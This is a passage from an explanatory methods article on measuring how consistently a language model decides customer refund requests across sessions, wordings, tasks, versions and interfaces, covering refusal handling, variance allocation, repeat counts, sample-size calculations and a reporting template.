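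Suppose 100 sessions through the API produce 90 approvals and 10 denials, while 100 sessions in the chat product produce 70 approvals, 10 denials and 20 refusals to decide.

| Treatment of the refusals | Approval rate in the chat product |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.5% |
| Count all as denials | 70% |
| Count all as approvals | 90% |

With the refusals left out, the estimated gap between the interfaces is 2.5 points, but the true gap in what the model would have decided could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points. *JudgeSense* recommends reporting such worst-case bounds alongside the estimate.

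The simplest remedy for an agreement rate is to count a refusal as a third decision, since a customer who receives one hasn't got her refund. Two chat sessions then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.54. Excluding refusals would raise this to 0.78. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) similarly points out that a test of bias can't detect uneven refusals if its software filters them out before scoring.

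*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves refusals out of its main analysis but counts missing answers for each model and condition. It then fills in each missing answer with the most common answer to that item and repeats the analysis. Comparing the two analyses is useful, but filling in answers this way makes a model look more consistent than it was.

### Spending a fixed number of sessions

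The invented variances from the leniency example were 1 for a model's general leniency, 2 for wording, 3 for task, 1 each for version and interface, and 0.5 for the residual. Averaging over several levels of a facet divides its variance by the number of levels. With five wordings, six tasks, two versions and two interfaces, and one session in each of the 120 cells, the coefficient is

1 / (1 + 2/5 + 3/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 0.5/120) = 0.34

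Other ways to spend the same 120 sessions per model give different results.

| Design | Coefficient for new wordings, tasks, versions and interfaces |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 120 times | 0.125 |
| 120 tasks, each with its own wording, on one version and one interface | 0.33 |
| Five wordings × six tasks × two versions × two interfaces | 0.34 |
| 30 tasks, each with its own wording, × two versions × two interfaces | 0.46 |

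The design with 30 tasks measures leniency best, but it can't separate the effect of wording from that of task, because no task has two wordings. Adding only tasks and wordings can't raise the coefficient above 0.5, because two versions and two interfaces still leave a variance of 1. If the shop uses only these two interfaces, equally often, it doesn't need to generalise to others. Half of the interface variance then counts as part of what the shop wants to measure, and the coefficient of the 120-cell design rises from 0.34 to 0.52.

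However, running one session per cell gives the tester no pairs of sessions for measuring fresh-start consistency. If she can't run 12 sessions in every cell, she can run repeated sessions in a dozen cells chosen at random and one session in each of the others.

Real data also support adding new conditions rather than more repeats. In Hung's study, doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516 with the same number of scores. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared several forms of the same moral questions and found that repeats accounted for a median of only 9.8% of the variance between forms.

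### Messing's allocation of calls

Messing turns this reasoning into a method. The tester runs a small pilot, estimates how much each facet contributes, and projects the error of designs that she hasn't run. For a benchmark with *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* graders and *R* repeats, the main terms of the variance of the average score are

σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(wording)/*V* + σ²(grader)/*M* + σ²(repeat)/(*N* × *V* × *M* × *R*)

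The full formula adds temperature, cell-level error and interactions between facets. The variance between repeats is already divided by the number of items, wordings and graders, so extra repeats can usually remove little more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar result. More items reduce the variance between items, and more repeats reduce only the noise from individual calls, so the best split between items and repeats depends on the size of these two sources of variance.

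On AILuminate, where the choice of grader mattered most, Messing projected that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%. This takes nine times as many calls. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three graders would reduce the error by only another 5%, and would take 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

Messing also compared ways of estimating accuracy on MMLU, using the same number of calls for each. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned allocation. When each question was asked once in a single wording, the error stopped falling after all 200 questions had been used. Under the planned allocation, the remaining calls went to new wordings, and the error fell to about half that of the single-wording method.

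Interfaces can be handled in the same way. Messing counts an agent's harness as a form of wording and reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that 17 models had attempted in six harnesses. The published intervals, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once the intervals included variation between harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. (Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good.)

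In Messing's applications, one or two facets usually accounted for most of the variance, but they weren't the same ones each time, so the shop can't copy the percentages from another benchmark.

### The Dice Roll Method's pilot rule

Żatuchin's protocol answers a narrower question, namely how many repeats each cell needs. The reliability of a cell's average over *n* runs is

*G* = σ²(cell) / (σ²(cell) + σ²(residual)/*n*)

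Setting *G* to 0.8 gives *n* = 4 × σ²(residual)/σ²(cell). Żatuchin recommends a pilot of about ten runs per cell to estimate the two variances.

The results differ widely between datasets. In one, three models answered 250 different questions five times each, and Żatuchin counted the brands they named. The reliability was 0.96 at five runs, and a single run would have been enough for 0.8. In another, one model answered five versions of one question about gifts, and the reliability was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The rule's point estimate for reaching 0.8 there was 56 runs, but there was too little data to determine the number reliably.

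The reliability is only 0.27 because the five versions led to similar numbers of brands. A cell here is one model with one prompt, so differences between prompts count as the signal, and a low value doesn't mean that the model was unstable across those versions. For the shop, this would be good news, because rewording the prompt had little effect on the number of brands. The shop has to decide which differences it wants to measure before it applies the rule.

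The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew these recommendations after finding that they were based on figures from synthetic data. The pilot rule has better support. In three datasets collected by other researchers, 37 of 39 preregistered tests of the predicted reliability succeeded, and the other two succeeded in part. None of these datasets concerned brands. Żatuchin heads a company that sells a product based on the protocol.

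### Enough runs to detect a change

A study can produce reliable averages and still have too few runs to detect a difference between two conditions. In Żatuchin's simulations for one model and one prompt, five runs per condition gave only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference in brand counts. Reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25 runs per condition.

For the refund, suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approvals from 90% to 85% after an update, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent runs she needs per version is

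*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 runs per version. The full design has 720 first answers per version, so it can detect a five-point fall in the average across its 30 requests. For any single request it has only 24 runs per version, enough to detect a fall from 90% to somewhere below 60%.

The tester can't reach the required sample size by counting second answers from the same session. If the two answers in each session have a correlation of 0.5, then 680 answers from 340 sessions carry about as much information as 450 independent ones. A fault that affects a whole day's calls, as may have happened in Yang and Wang's tests of Opus 5, would also break independence, so the tester should spread the runs over several days and alternate between versions.

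### A reporting template

The results fit in one table. The example below uses invented figures for a shop that tested two snapshots through the API but never tested its chat product.

| Kind | What varied | Levels | Agreement rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session repeatability | Turn at which the request came | 2 | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) |
| Fresh-start consistency | Session | 12 per cell | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.90) |
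| Cross-task consistency: rewording | Wording | 5 per task | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.84) |
| Cross-task consistency: type of task | Task | 6 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.74) |
| Temporal stability | Snapshot, on the same days | 2 | 0.83 (0.78 to 0.88) |
| Cross-interface consistency | Nothing | 1 | Not tested |

A facet with only one level always gets "not tested", however many sessions the study had. Hung's design table similarly lists three planned facets that the study ran at only one level, because these facets also limit its conclusions.

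Below the table, the shop should list the dates, the model identifiers, the settings, the grader's version and the number of refusals in each condition. If it tested several models, it should also list their approval rates by task, since readers can't tell from the agreement rate of 0.62 whether lenient models stay lenient.

The intervals should reflect differences between requests as well as between sessions. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the benchmark questions, using the same sample for both interfaces each time. The shop can do this with its 30 requests, although six tasks are too few for a precise interval on the task row. Its interval for temporal stability describes only the one update between its two snapshots, and the next update could change behaviour more or less.
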